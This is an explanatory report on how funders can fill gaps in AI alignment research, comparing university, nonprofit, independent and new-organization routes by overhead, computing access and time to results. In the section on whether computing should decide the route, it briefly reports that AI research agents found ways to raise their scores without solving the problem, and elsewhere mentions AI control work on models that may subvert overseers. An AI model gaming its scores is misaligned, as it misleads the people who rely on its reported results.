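# Founding new organizations or funding existing groups to fill gaps in AI alignment research

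## What are the ways to fund work on a neglected alignment problem?

The UK government's February 2026 press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes AI alignment as the effort to make advanced AI systems reliably act as people intend, without unintended or harmful behavior. In *The Alignment Project*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, splits the research into two questions: how to stop an AI system from carrying out a dangerous action even when it attempts one, and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

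AI companies do a good deal of alignment research. Outside the companies, much of it depends on grants from foundations, individual donors and governments. A funder who thinks too few people are working on an important problem can pay a university lab, an established nonprofit or an independent researcher to work on it, or back founders who will build an organization around it.

### Gaps, and why they persist

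An alignment gap is a research problem that people consider important for making AI systems act as intended, but that few or no people work on. Effort in the field is very uneven. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts technical AI safety at about 600 full-time equivalents, double the estimate for 2022. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), by the consultancy Arb Research, estimates that more than 500 people work on a single family of methods, which repeatedly adjust a model's outputs and are already used by most AI companies. The two estimates count different people, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. Arb Research estimates that between 2 and 20 people work on weak-to-strong generalization, which means using weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

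Counts of published work are just as lopsided. The same review lists 57 outputs from people who attack current models to see what goes wrong, and four on asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method becomes safe if it has enough data, time and computing power. These numbers are rough because Arb's researchers spent only about two hours on each entry. A low count also isn't enough to establish a gap, since researchers may have looked at a direction and judged it hopeless. Somebody still has to argue that the problem matters.

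Gaps can persist even when funders want to fill them. The main reason, according to Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, is that it receives no promising applications for most of the work it would like to see. Its examples include better specifications of how models should behave and tools for detecting dangerous AI behavior in everyday use. EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds, says the shortage starts earlier, because the field has many courses and fellowships that train people but much less that helps anyone start an organization those people could join.

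Existing groups have their own plans. The founders of Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 to work on alignment theory, argue that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that urgent work on current systems draws in even researchers who join to do something else. They also say that no large organization specialized in theory, and that small nonprofits struggle to pay for the engineering needed to apply theory to the largest models. The founders were raising money when they made this case, and other theory groups were growing. Still, it is common for a problem to fall just outside every group's plans.

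A funder's staff can define a project, look for someone to lead it and persuade that person to take the money, which Coefficient Giving calls active grantmaking. This takes far more staff time than assessing renewals and incoming applications. Funders told 80,000 Hours that a lack of grantmakers limits how much they give (*Grantmaking for AI safety*). 80,000 Hours is a careers nonprofit whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

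### What the money is for and who receives it

A project grant pays for a specific piece of work, usually with a budget and an end date. An organization can spend general support however it chooses. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, $25.6 million of general support over three years, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Many grants fall between the two. According to 80,000 Hours, a grantmaker may fund only part of a group's work, promise more money if the group reaches certain milestones, or back the team for a different project from the one it proposed.

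Many donors give through a donor-advised fund, an account held at a charity, which normally pays out to other charities. A lone researcher or new team is not a charity, so they usually use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and administers money for a project with no legal entity of its own. Convergence offers this service in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. The sponsor holds the funds, issues contracts, pays salaries, files tax returns and checks that the money serves a charitable purpose, while the researchers remain responsible for the research, fundraising and hiring. Convergence charges about 7% of what the project spends and looks for projects that spend at least $100,000 a year. Ashgro, a sponsor that works only with AI safety projects, typically takes 5% to 10%.

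Funders of new organizations use terms borrowed from startup investing. Pre-seed money pays founders to test an idea, seed money pays for the launch, and scale funding pays for growth. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, a public call for people to found AI safety organizations. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, pre-seed grants run from $200,000 to $2 million over 9 to 18 months, seed grants from $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months, and scale funding from $20 million to more than $200 million. A team can take pre-seed money before it forms a legal entity. By the seed stage, it needs its own entity or a fiscal sponsor, or must be ready to arrange one quickly.

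### The four routes

A funder can support **a university lab**, where the university employs the researchers and receives the grant. A professor chooses the question, but often within a funder's call for proposals, and the money is nearly always a project grant. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI runs for a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies, is a large recent example. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, from which the organizers shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will apply the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems. Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million, and UK AISI could add computing credits and advice from its alignment researchers. When such a grant ends, the funder can decline to renew it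 and the professor can turn to another subject. Neither decision closes the lab or ends the professor's job, though a postdoctoral researcher may well lose theirs.

**An established nonprofit** research organization already has staff, management and a record when the grant is made. It employs the researchers, and its managers decide what they work on. A funder who wants to fill a particular gap can offer a project grant, as the Alignment Project did for LawZero, the nonprofit founded by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Or the funder can pay for growth and trust the managers' judgment. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a recommendation of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab known for its research on AI control, which means getting useful work from AI systems that may be trying to subvert their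 overseers.

Managers can drop a project at any time, subject to the terms of the grant. A funder has less power to end the work when others are also paying for it. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, whose backers include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If one of them left, the others could keep the work going.

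**A grant to an independent researcher** pays a person who has no employer. The researcher usually proposes the question, and the funder accepts or declines. These grants are small. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main source of them, made more than 820 awards between 2017 and 2026, totaling just under $35 million, or less than $43,000 on average. That figure includes awards to young organizations as well as to individuals. The researcher can stop at will, and the funder can end the arrangement by not renewing the grant. *Closing the LTFF* (2026), in which one of the fund's outgoing managers explains its closure, lists grants to individuals among those that took disproportionate time and created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund.

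A funder can back **a new organization**, which the founders set up and which then employs them and anyone they hire. The founders choose the research question, though a funder who practices active grantmaking may have sketched it beforehand. Project Tailwind publishes a list of initiatives it wants, and Coefficient Giving invites founders with a better idea to pitch that instead. Because the money pays for an organization as well as research, its conditions often concern growth. Resolution's first grant, for example, has a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The founders and their board formally decide whether the organization continues, but in practice a sole funder, as Coefficient Giving is for Resolution for now, can also end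 it by declining to renew.

### Hybrids

Many arrangements combine these routes, such as a new team inside an existing nonprofit. Coefficient Giving tells applicants to Project Tailwind that some ideas fit better in an organization that already has the expertise, reputation or scarce resources they need, and it invites pitches for new teams inside such organizations. The host organization employs the team and can close it, while the team's leader has some of a founder's freedom to hire and set direction.

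Another option is a center inside a university, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The university still legally employs the staff and receives the grants. But the center has its own director, name and research program, which can outlast any one project, and donors can support the program as a whole.

A fiscally sponsored project looks like a new organization but is legally part of an existing one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $165,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network, which works on the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. The money goes to a charity, Ashgro, for the stated purpose of general support of technical research, so the team has wide freedom without needing its own legal entity. Some sponsors offer more than bookkeeping. The research nonprofit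 Rethink Priorities, through its *Special Projects* program, also helps new projects with recruitment and operations. Some teams stay with a sponsor indefinitely. *How to accelerate your new EA organization* describes others that rely on their sponsor less as they build their own staff.

A new organization may draw its staff from existing groups. All seven people on Resolution's founding team came from AISI's alignment team or from Timaeus, an existing nonprofit. For a funder, Resolution therefore adds an organization to the field but, at first, mostly regroups existing researchers.

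### The funders and the money available

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and supports all four routes. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and young projects from 2017 until August 2026, when EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mostly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on the advice of part-time recommenders; Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026. Manifund is an online platform where researchers post public proposals, which people with a delegated budget, called regrantors, can fund within days. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, concentrates on academic research.

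Two British public bodies have also funded alignment research. UK AISI's Alignment Project has awarded about £27 million but is closed to applications. UK AISI says a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government created to back ambitious research, helped fund the Alignment Project and joined a 2026 call for work on the safety of interacting AI systems.

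Total funding has grown very fast. 80,000 Hours estimates that donations to AI safety were around $9 million in 2017. The table uses Manifund's estimates, last updated on November 1, 2026, and the sums come from adding those figures.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
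| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2 million | $4 million |
| Eight other funders | at least $105 million | $756 million |
| Sum | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

The sums count some money twice because it passes from one funder to another. They also cover far more than alignment research, since policy work, security and training programs all count as AI safety. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made a little over $150 million of grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from the research training program MATS. So alignment research probably receives well under half of the total, though nobody publishes an exact split.

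### Where the routes differ

A funder choosing among the routes has to weigh indirect costs, or overhead, which is spending on buildings, administration and compliance that can't be charged to a single project. Access to computing power also matters, because some alignment experiments need a lot of it, though some theory needs almost none. Another consideration is time to first results, measured from the funder's decision to act on a gap until the first research output that others can use. On some routes this includes months of hiring. Universities also train students and lend a new subject legitimacy, which may matter as much as the papers when few people work in a field.

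Founder selection risk is the chance that the people chosen to start an organization cannot run it or do the research well. A research direction can also fail even when capable people pursue it, and a professor, a nonprofit's manager, a lone grantee and a founder with forty employees have very different options when it does. The effect of any grant also depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. This includes whether the same researchers would have taken up the problem anyway, and what they gave up to work on it.

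## How much of a grant goes to overhead on each route?

Overhead rates are hard to compare across routes because each percentage applies to a different sum. A university with a 55% rate keeps about a third of a grant, and often less, while a fiscal sponsor with a 7% fee keeps close to 7% but provides far fewer services.

### How US universities charge indirect costs

In a federal research grant, direct costs are expenses for a single project, such as researchers' pay and supplies. Each university negotiates a rate with one federal agency for indirect costs, which are shared across projects, and other agencies generally apply the same rate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Indirect Costs Policy for Research Grants* (2026). A rate usually lasts two to four years.

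The university applies its rate to a base called modified total direct costs. This base leaves out equipment, capital spending, rent, tuition, scholarships, fellowships and a few other items. It also leaves out most of the money that the university passes on to other institutions, since only the first $50,000 of each such subaward counts. The formula is:

Total grant = direct costs + (rate × modified total direct costs)

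If the indirect cost rate applies to every direct cost, the money left for research is the total grant divided by one plus the rate. At a 55% rate, a $1,000,000 grant leaves about $645,000 for research ($1,000,000 ÷ 1.55) and $355,000 for indirect costs.

Now suppose the project spends $150,000 on tuition and an expensive server. The university charges no overhead on those items, so about $698,000 goes to the research and $302,000 to indirect costs. The effective rate is 43% of direct costs, although the negotiated rate is still 55%.

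Real grants have a similar gap between negotiated and effective rates. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 economics study of 354 institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Their negotiated rates averaged 58%, but their effective rates averaged 42%. In fiscal year 2025, $9.5 billion of the $34 billion that NIH awarded, or 28%, went to indirect costs. Overhead on an alignment grant depends heavily on who does the work, because tuition is a large part of a PhD student's cost and is exempt from overhead, while nearly all of a postdoc's cost is subject to it.

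### What foundations pay

Most alignment grants to universities come from private funders, who set their own limits on overhead. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* caps universities' overhead at 10% of total direct costs, which leaves about $909,000 of a $1,000,000 grant for research. Universities can't charge overhead on money they pass to subgrantees. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, the university limit is non-negotiable, and other organizations can typically charge up to 15%. Giving What We Can's *Policy on indirect costs* sets the same 10% limit for project grants made through its donation platform.

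These limits are ordinary for private philanthropy. Carnegie Mellon University's undated list for researchers, *Foundation Relations Administrative Fee Information*, gives 20% for the Ford Foundation, 10% for Gates Foundation grants to US universities and 0% for some smaller foundations.

A common objection is that the university subsidizes the work. A 55% rate applied to all $909,000 of a project's research costs would bring the university $500,000 for indirect costs. Under Coefficient Giving's limit, it receives $91,000 and has to find the rest elsewhere or go without.

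The true subsidy is probably smaller than that $409,000 gap. A negotiated rate is an average across the whole institution, including laboratories with costly ventilation and animal care, whereas an alignment theorist needs a desk and some administrative help. Foundations also classify costs differently. The Grable Foundation, which is on Carnegie Mellon's list, pays no percentage for overhead but will consider administrative expenses listed and justified in the project budget. The university still has to pay for the building, and it can absorb the shortfall more easily while such grants make up a small part of its research income.

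### The dispute over a federal cap

In February 2025, NIH announced a 15% cap on overhead, pointing to the low rates that foundations pay. The cap would have covered existing grants to universities as well as new ones. The Departments of Energy and Defense and the National Science Foundation (NSF) soon announced 15% caps too. A study cited by the Congressional Research Service estimated that most universities would lose 15% to 20% of their annual NIH funding if direct costs stayed the same.

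Universities and their associations sued, and courts blocked all four caps. In January 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the ruling against NIH, holding that the cap violated the health department's own regulations and a provision that Congress has included in spending laws since fiscal year 2018. The administration then let the deadline for a Supreme Court appeal pass and dropped its appeals in the other three cases, according to *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies.

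Congress has since extended the protection beyond NIH. APLU's *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026), a compilation by an association of public universities, reproduces the laws. For fiscal year 2026, these laws require NSF, NASA and the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Defense to apply negotiated rates as the agencies did in 2024.

The administration has kept trying other ways to lower the rates. Its budget request for fiscal year 2027 again includes a 15% cap for NIH. In May 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a rule that would not change rate negotiations but would require agencies to prefer applicants with lower indirect cost rates, all else being equal. The rule would also stop universities from charging most publication costs to a grant without advance approval, according to *OMB Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance* (2026) by COGR, AAU and APLU, three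 associations of research institutions that oppose the rule.

In September, Congress barred OMB from finalizing the rule before December 11, 2026. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from a biology association, warns that nothing prevents OMB from acting after that date. Several agencies have meanwhile tried to add parts of the proposal to their own policies, according to a coalition letter described in Knott's *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026). Spending bills in both chambers would keep the 2024 rates for another year. As of early December, the bills are not law, and universities still charge their negotiated rates.

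None of this changes what a private funder pays. It could make universities less willing to accept 10%, because losing federal overhead money would leave them less to cover shortfalls elsewhere. Under the associations' own proposal, the FAIR model, grants would pay the actual shared costs of each project. *Congressional Relief from Indirect Cost Rate Caps for Grantees* (2025), by the law firm Venable, describes the model as largely moving costs from the indirect pool into shared direct costs. If universities adopted those categories for all grants, foundations might find some building and support costs in the budgets they receive.

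### Fiscal sponsors' fees

A team that uses Convergence as its fiscal sponsor pays a fee of about 7% of its spending, or roughly $65,000 from a $1,000,000 grant. Ashgro charges 5% to 10%, depending on the project's size, complexity and number of employees. Some sponsors reduce the percentage as a project grows. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's undated listing *Rethink Charity* gives a fee of 7% on the first $200,000, 3.5% on the next $800,000 and 2% on anything more.

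| Arrangement for a $1,000,000 grant | Indirect costs or fee | Left for the project |
|---|---|---|
| University, 55% on all direct costs | $355,000 | $645,000 |
| University, 55%, with $150,000 outside the base | $302,000 | $698,000 |
| Nonprofit at Coefficient Giving's typical 15% limit | $130,000 | $870,000 |
| University at Coefficient Giving's 10% limit | $91,000 | $909,000 |
| Ashgro, 5% to 10% of revenue | $50,000–$100,000 | $900,000–$950,000 |
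| Convergence, 7% of spending | $65,000 | $935,000 |
| Rethink Charity's sliding scale | $42,000 | $958,000 |

The sponsors look cheap partly because they do less. A sponsored team generally has to pay for its own office out of what remains of the grant after the sponsor's fee. A grant paid directly to an independent researcher carries no overhead charge, but the researcher has to cover taxes, insurance and a desk from it. The funder's staff also have to handle the paperwork, which helped make such grants a burden for the Long-Term Future Fund.

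### What a new organization has to pay for

A new organization that becomes its own legal entity has to pay for legal work, insurance, accounting and someone to run operations before it produces any research. Many of these costs grow more slowly than the staff does. The figures below are illustrative round assumptions for a US nonprofit.

| Shared cost per year | 5 staff (4 researchers) | 25 staff (22 researchers) |
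|---|---|---|
| Legal work, insurance and filings | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Bookkeeping, payroll and audit | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Operations staff at $150,000 each | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| Office at $12,000 per person | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $930,000 |
| Per researcher | $75,000 | about $42,000 |

The cost per researcher falls by more than 40%. Nearly all of the saving comes from operations staff and professional services, because each person still needs office space. The table excludes management, which also takes time from a small team. If one of the four researchers is the founder and spends half the year on hiring and fundraising, the organization loses an eighth of its research time. The savings do not keep growing with size, because a group of 25 will probably need a full-time director and several research managers.

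These numbers help explain why small teams use sponsors. Suppose each researcher costs $200,000 in pay and benefits. The five-person organization then spends $1.1 million a year, and a 7% fee comes to $77,000, less than the $90,000 it would otherwise pay for legal work and accounting. The larger organization spends about $5.3 million, so the same percentage comes to $373,000, roughly twice what it would pay for those services itself. *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, whose author works for a sponsor, similarly argues that a small group can share a team with a range of skills for less than the cost of a full-time operations employee, while a larger one can afford its own specialists.

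Both organizations would also struggle to cover their costs with project grants that limit indirect costs to 15%. Shared costs come to 38% of researchers' pay in the small organization and 21% in the large one. Either would need general support or a funder that lets it charge some office and operations costs directly to projects. The Hewlett Foundation's *Indirect Cost Policy* (2019), for example, does not apply to general support.

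### What a year of research costs

The full cost of a researcher-year depends on pay as well as overhead. The next table again assumes round US figures and excludes computing costs. A PhD student costs $50,000 in pay and benefits plus $30,000 in tuition. A postdoc costs $95,000 and an independent researcher $100,000, including taxes and a workspace. The nonprofit researchers cost $200,000 each, as before. The university's overhead rate is 55%, and the last column applies Coefficient Giving's limits of 10% for universities and 15% for other organizations.

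| One year of work | Direct cost | Shared costs or fee | Full cost | Funder pays under the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD student | $80,000 | $28,000 | $108,000 | $88,000 |
| Postdoc | $95,000 | $52,000 | $147,000 | $105,000 |
| Independent researcher with a 7% sponsor | $100,000 | $7,000 | $107,000 | $107,000 |
| Researcher at a 25-person nonprofit | $200,000 | $42,000 | $242,000 | $230,000 |
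| Researcher at a 5-person nonprofit | $200,000 | $75,000 | $275,000 | $230,000 |

Pay accounts for most of the cost difference between the university and the nonprofits. If the larger nonprofit paid $120,000 instead of $200,000, its researchers would cost $162,000 each, much closer to the cost of a postdoc. The Long-Term Future Fund's average award of less than $43,000 would cover only about five months of the independent researcher's work.

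A year of funding also pays for different things on each route. A PhD student spends part of the year learning and taking courses, and the university often pays for much of the professor's supervision. An independent researcher may have no supervisor. Cost per year is therefore a poor measure of value for money unless a funder also considers how much good research each person produces.

Public tax filings can help a funder check such estimates for a real organization. A US charity's annual return, Form 990, divides spending among programs, management and fundraising. The MacArthur Foundation's *Indirect Cost Policy* draws on the returns of more than 130,000 nonprofits to estimate the indirect costs of financially healthy ones. Dividing an alignment nonprofit's total spending by its number of researchers can be misleading because the total may include computing, conferences or fellowships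 for people outside the organization.

### Why low overhead need not mean cheap research

The 25-person nonprofit has a lower overhead rate than the university, 21% against 55%, but a year of one of its researchers' work costs about $95,000 more than a year of a postdoc's. Raising everyone's pay would lower the nonprofit's rate further. At $300,000 per researcher, the same shared costs would come to 14%, just inside Coefficient Giving's usual limit, but the research would cost $100,000 more per person.

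Cutting overhead can also hide administrative costs in researchers' time. Suppose the five-person organization saves $150,000 by not having an operations manager, but its four researchers each spend a fifth of the year on payroll, contracts and travel bookings. At $200,000 per researcher, that work takes up $160,000 of research time, which is still recorded as research in the accounts.

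## How do researchers on each route get computing power?

The researcher-year costs in the tables above exclude computing, which can add anywhere from almost nothing to more than the researcher's pay. The amount depends more on the kind of alignment work than on who employs the researcher.

### What alignment experiments need

Theoretical research needs the least computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) places it at the modest end of a range that runs up to experiments with specialized hardware, very large datasets and technical staff. A mathematician proving results about a training method needs a laptop and perhaps a subscription to an AI model. Testing the theory on a large model costs more.

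Many experiments study a commercial model by sending it prompts through an API, an interface for programs, and measuring the replies. The company runs the model on its own machines and charges by the amount of text. A small study might cost a few hundred dollars, while one with long conversations and many repeated trials can cost thousands.

Other experiments need a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Companies keep the weights of most commercial models secret, so researchers who want to look inside a model, or retrain it freely, download an open-weight one and run it on graphics processors (GPUs). Adjusting a small model this way is cheap. Pre-training, or training a model from scratch, takes much longer. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) estimates from timed tests that four A100s, which are common data-center GPUs, could reproduce a language model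 with 1 billion parameters in 18 days and one with 6.9 billion in 170 days.

AI agents that do research are a newer expense. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents built on Anthropic's Claude a problem in weak-to-strong generalization, one of the thinly staffed directions in Arb Research's review. A score of 0 means the trained model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as a strong model trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and API calls, or $22 per agent-hour. The models the agents trained were small, and each training run took less than two hours.

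In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner estimate that each AI agent cost roughly $4 an hour in API fees alone, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Teams of five agents worked for up to 48 hours on one fault at a time, such as deception or flattery, so a team's API bill was at most about $960. Each method the agents tried got about 30 minutes of training on a single H200 GPU. Experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, although the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

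The table combines these figures with some rough estimates. It assumes that a rented GPU costs $3 an hour, which is an illustrative price.

| Work | Computing used | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Laptop, AI subscription | Up to a few thousand dollars a year |
| Testing a commercial model | API calls | Hundreds to thousands of dollars per study |
| Retraining a small open-weight model once | One GPU for two hours | $6 |
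| Pre-training a 1-billion-parameter model once | Four GPUs for 18 days | $5,200 |
| Wen and colleagues' agent experiment | 800 agent-hours, with GPUs | $18,000 |
| Steady work on open-weight models | Four GPUs for a year | $105,000 |

The cost of a single run is often a poor estimate of a project's cost, because researchers repeat runs, change settings and abandon approaches. The last row is closer to what an experimental team needs in its budget.

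### What academic groups have

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. Some complained of waiting two to three days for a GPU, and 41% said their cluster could not run a job across several machines, which rules out many experiments on larger models. Khandelwal's team recruited respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, and about 60% were PhD students, so the sample may not represent professors with large labs.

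*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found a similar number. It examined thousands of papers from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, while the mean was 46 because a few projects used very large numbers. Published papers probably understate the computing power that research takes. For 46% of the 140 papers where the two figures could be compared, the surveyed author reported using more GPUs than the paper listed. Such studies also miss projects that people never started because they lacked the hardware.

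Newer counts are scarce. In November 2026, Allen and Taufer were still citing the 2024 survey for how much computing power academics have. According to an NSF workshop report, *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), few researchers would need hundreds of GPUs for weeks, but many would need four to eight for interactive use. Four to eight GPUs would cover most alignment work on small open-weight models, including each training run in the two agent experiments.

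More hardware seems to help somewhat. Hao and colleagues found that citations were modestly linked to the number of GPUs and more strongly linked to total processing power. Well-equipped institutions also tend to have better-known researchers and wider networks, so hardware may explain only part of the link.

### Where outsiders can get it

Professors usually turn first to their university's own cluster, and these clusters vary widely. Harvard's Kempner Institute offers faculty across the university up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days, which would cost about $138,000 at the assumed rental price. One respondent to the 2024 survey, a professor at a liberal arts college, had four desktop-grade GPUs in a single computer.

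US researchers can also apply to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a public-private program that has run as a pilot since 2024. It supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply. Applicants write a proposal of under three pages, hear back within three months and wait another one to three weeks for setup. They must use the resources within 12 months and make their results openly available. A smaller start-up request takes two weeks to review and gives access to one resource for up to three months. In January 2026, cloud offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia were paused, but several government-funded clusters had hundreds of recent GPUs.

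Nonprofits as well as universities can apply to NAIRR, so a new organization in the United States is not at a formal disadvantage. Independent researchers are at a disadvantage because users must work through an eligible US organization, and ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a call for proposals from a government supercomputing center, rules out requests from personal email addresses. Working through a fiscal sponsor might solve this. However, the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of computing time on the national computing resources that NSF supported between 2014 and 2023. NSF is now setting up an operations center to turn the NAIRR pilot into a lasting service.

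The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, runs a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs that is free to use for safety research, and has a team to support users. As of September 2025, it accepted new outside users only if they had AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences. An earlier application form was primarily for professors because capacity was limited.

AI companies give credits, mostly for their own services. OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 of API use, reviews applications every three months and cancels unused credits after a year. Anthropic gives free API credits for safety and alignment research, but they don't cover unreleased or experimental models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for retraining open-weight models. Its suggested topics include safeguards that survive later retraining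 and early signs that a model is gaming its reward.

The form of computing support may affect which experiments researchers run. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, analyzed 104,226 scientific papers and found that those acknowledging cloud or API credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use open-weight models, after allowing for field, year and type of funding. Papers acknowledging donated hardware or time on a shared cluster were slightly more likely to use them. A researcher can run any downloadable model on a GPU but can spend credits only with the company that issued them. However, the estimate for credits shrinks to 1.1 points and loses statistical significance among papers with complete data on authors' countries. Still, a funder filling a gap in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, has reason to check that credits give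 access to weights. Tinker's credits pay for work on open-weight models.

A shared hub or a fellowship may be the easiest way for independent researchers to get computing power. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers office space in San Francisco or Berlin, computing power, and grants that typically range from $30,000 to $100,000. It accepts individuals but strongly prefers people who will work on site, and its latest call closed in October 2026. Anthropic's fellowship for safety researchers provides roughly $60,000 of computing power per fellow over four months, according to the grants website Granted. Both agent experiments came at least partly from that program. By comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund's average award would rent four GPUs for about five months and leave nothing for living expenses.

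### What a dedicated organization gains

An organization with its own computing budget can reserve GPUs for a year and move them between projects, without waiting for a review committee or planning experiments around credits that expire. Its grant can also grow with its computing needs, as Resolution's can.

Engineers may be worth more than the reserved hardware. Somebody has to repair failed machines, update software and make training runs work across many GPUs. In a university lab, that is often a PhD student, who loses research time and has to be replaced after graduating. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the 25-person nonprofit in the earlier example would pay about $9,000 for each of its 22 researchers. The five-person nonprofit would pay $50,000 for each of its four, so researchers at a small new organization may also have to do this work themselves.

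Trišović and Sivaloganathan offer some indirect evidence that know-how matters. They found that papers with a coauthor from industry were 2.7 percentage points more likely to modify or build on a model, even after allowing for funding, credits and model size. They suggest that people bring their engineering experience with them, and warn against treating computing power as the only bottleneck. But companies may also send their researchers to projects that already planned to modify a model, which would produce the same pattern.

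Security could give an organization another advantage. Some alignment questions concern unreleased models or the internal workings of commercial ones, and a company risks leaks and theft when it shares either. An organization can hire security staff, restrict which devices connect to its systems and have all its employees sign the same agreement. This would be harder for a university lab, where students come and go and need to publish, though a university center with its own staff and locked-down machines could manage it. Even with these measures in place, a company could still refuse to share.

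Even a rich nonprofit lacks much of what a frontier company has. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that their way of eliciting the model's judgments was too crude. An outside group with the same success on small models could not have run that test. A nonprofit's own cluster would also fall behind quickly. Allen and Taufer cite an estimate that the computing used to train notable AI models doubles about every five months. At that rate, a cluster bought today would be about 28 times smaller, relative to those training runs, after two years.

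### Should computing power decide the route?

Researchers don't need a new organization to get enough computing power for most experiments on small open-weight models. A funder can give a university lab $105,000 to rent four GPUs for a year, and overhead would add at most $10,500 under Coefficient Giving's limit. Some funders already supply computing alongside the grant. UK AISI provided credits in the Alignment Project, and Schmidt Sciences' grantees can get access to the CAIS cluster. Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in GPU use between papers led by academics and those led by industry researchers, although companies dominated the projects with the most processing power.

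A university may even get hardware more cheaply. In 2024, a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Excluding electricity and staff, buying becomes cheaper than renting after about a year and a half. An established university usually has somewhere to put the machine and people who will use it after the grant ends. A new organization that might close or change direction within 18 months has good reason to rent.

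A dedicated organization makes more sense when the work needs several engineers, or access that a company will grant only to a group it trusts. Money alone doesn't secure either for a professor whose university pays engineers far less than the market does. An established nonprofit that already has the engineers and access agreements can provide both sooner than a new one.

Agents could make the budget a bigger obstacle. Running nine of them all year at $22 an hour would cost about $1.7 million, more than eight times the $200,000 assumed for a nonprofit researcher. A professor and two students could supervise such a team, but the largest Alignment Project grant, £1 million, would not pay for the agents for a year. A funder could give the same lab more money, but would then need to know that someone there had time to inspect the results, because Wen and colleagues' agents also found ways to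 raise their scores without solving the problem.

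## How long does each route take to produce first results?

A funder can usually expect a first paper within about a year on any of the four routes if suitable people are already in place. If they still have to be recruited, the wait is often much longer, and most of it comes before any research begins.

### The steps before a first result

Once a funder decides to act on a gap, someone has to find a person to do the work. The funder then has to assess the proposal, agree on a contract and send the money. Some groups also need a legal entity, staff or computing power before they can start. The last steps are doing the research and releasing it. Release is quick on every route because AI researchers usually post papers online without waiting for peer review.

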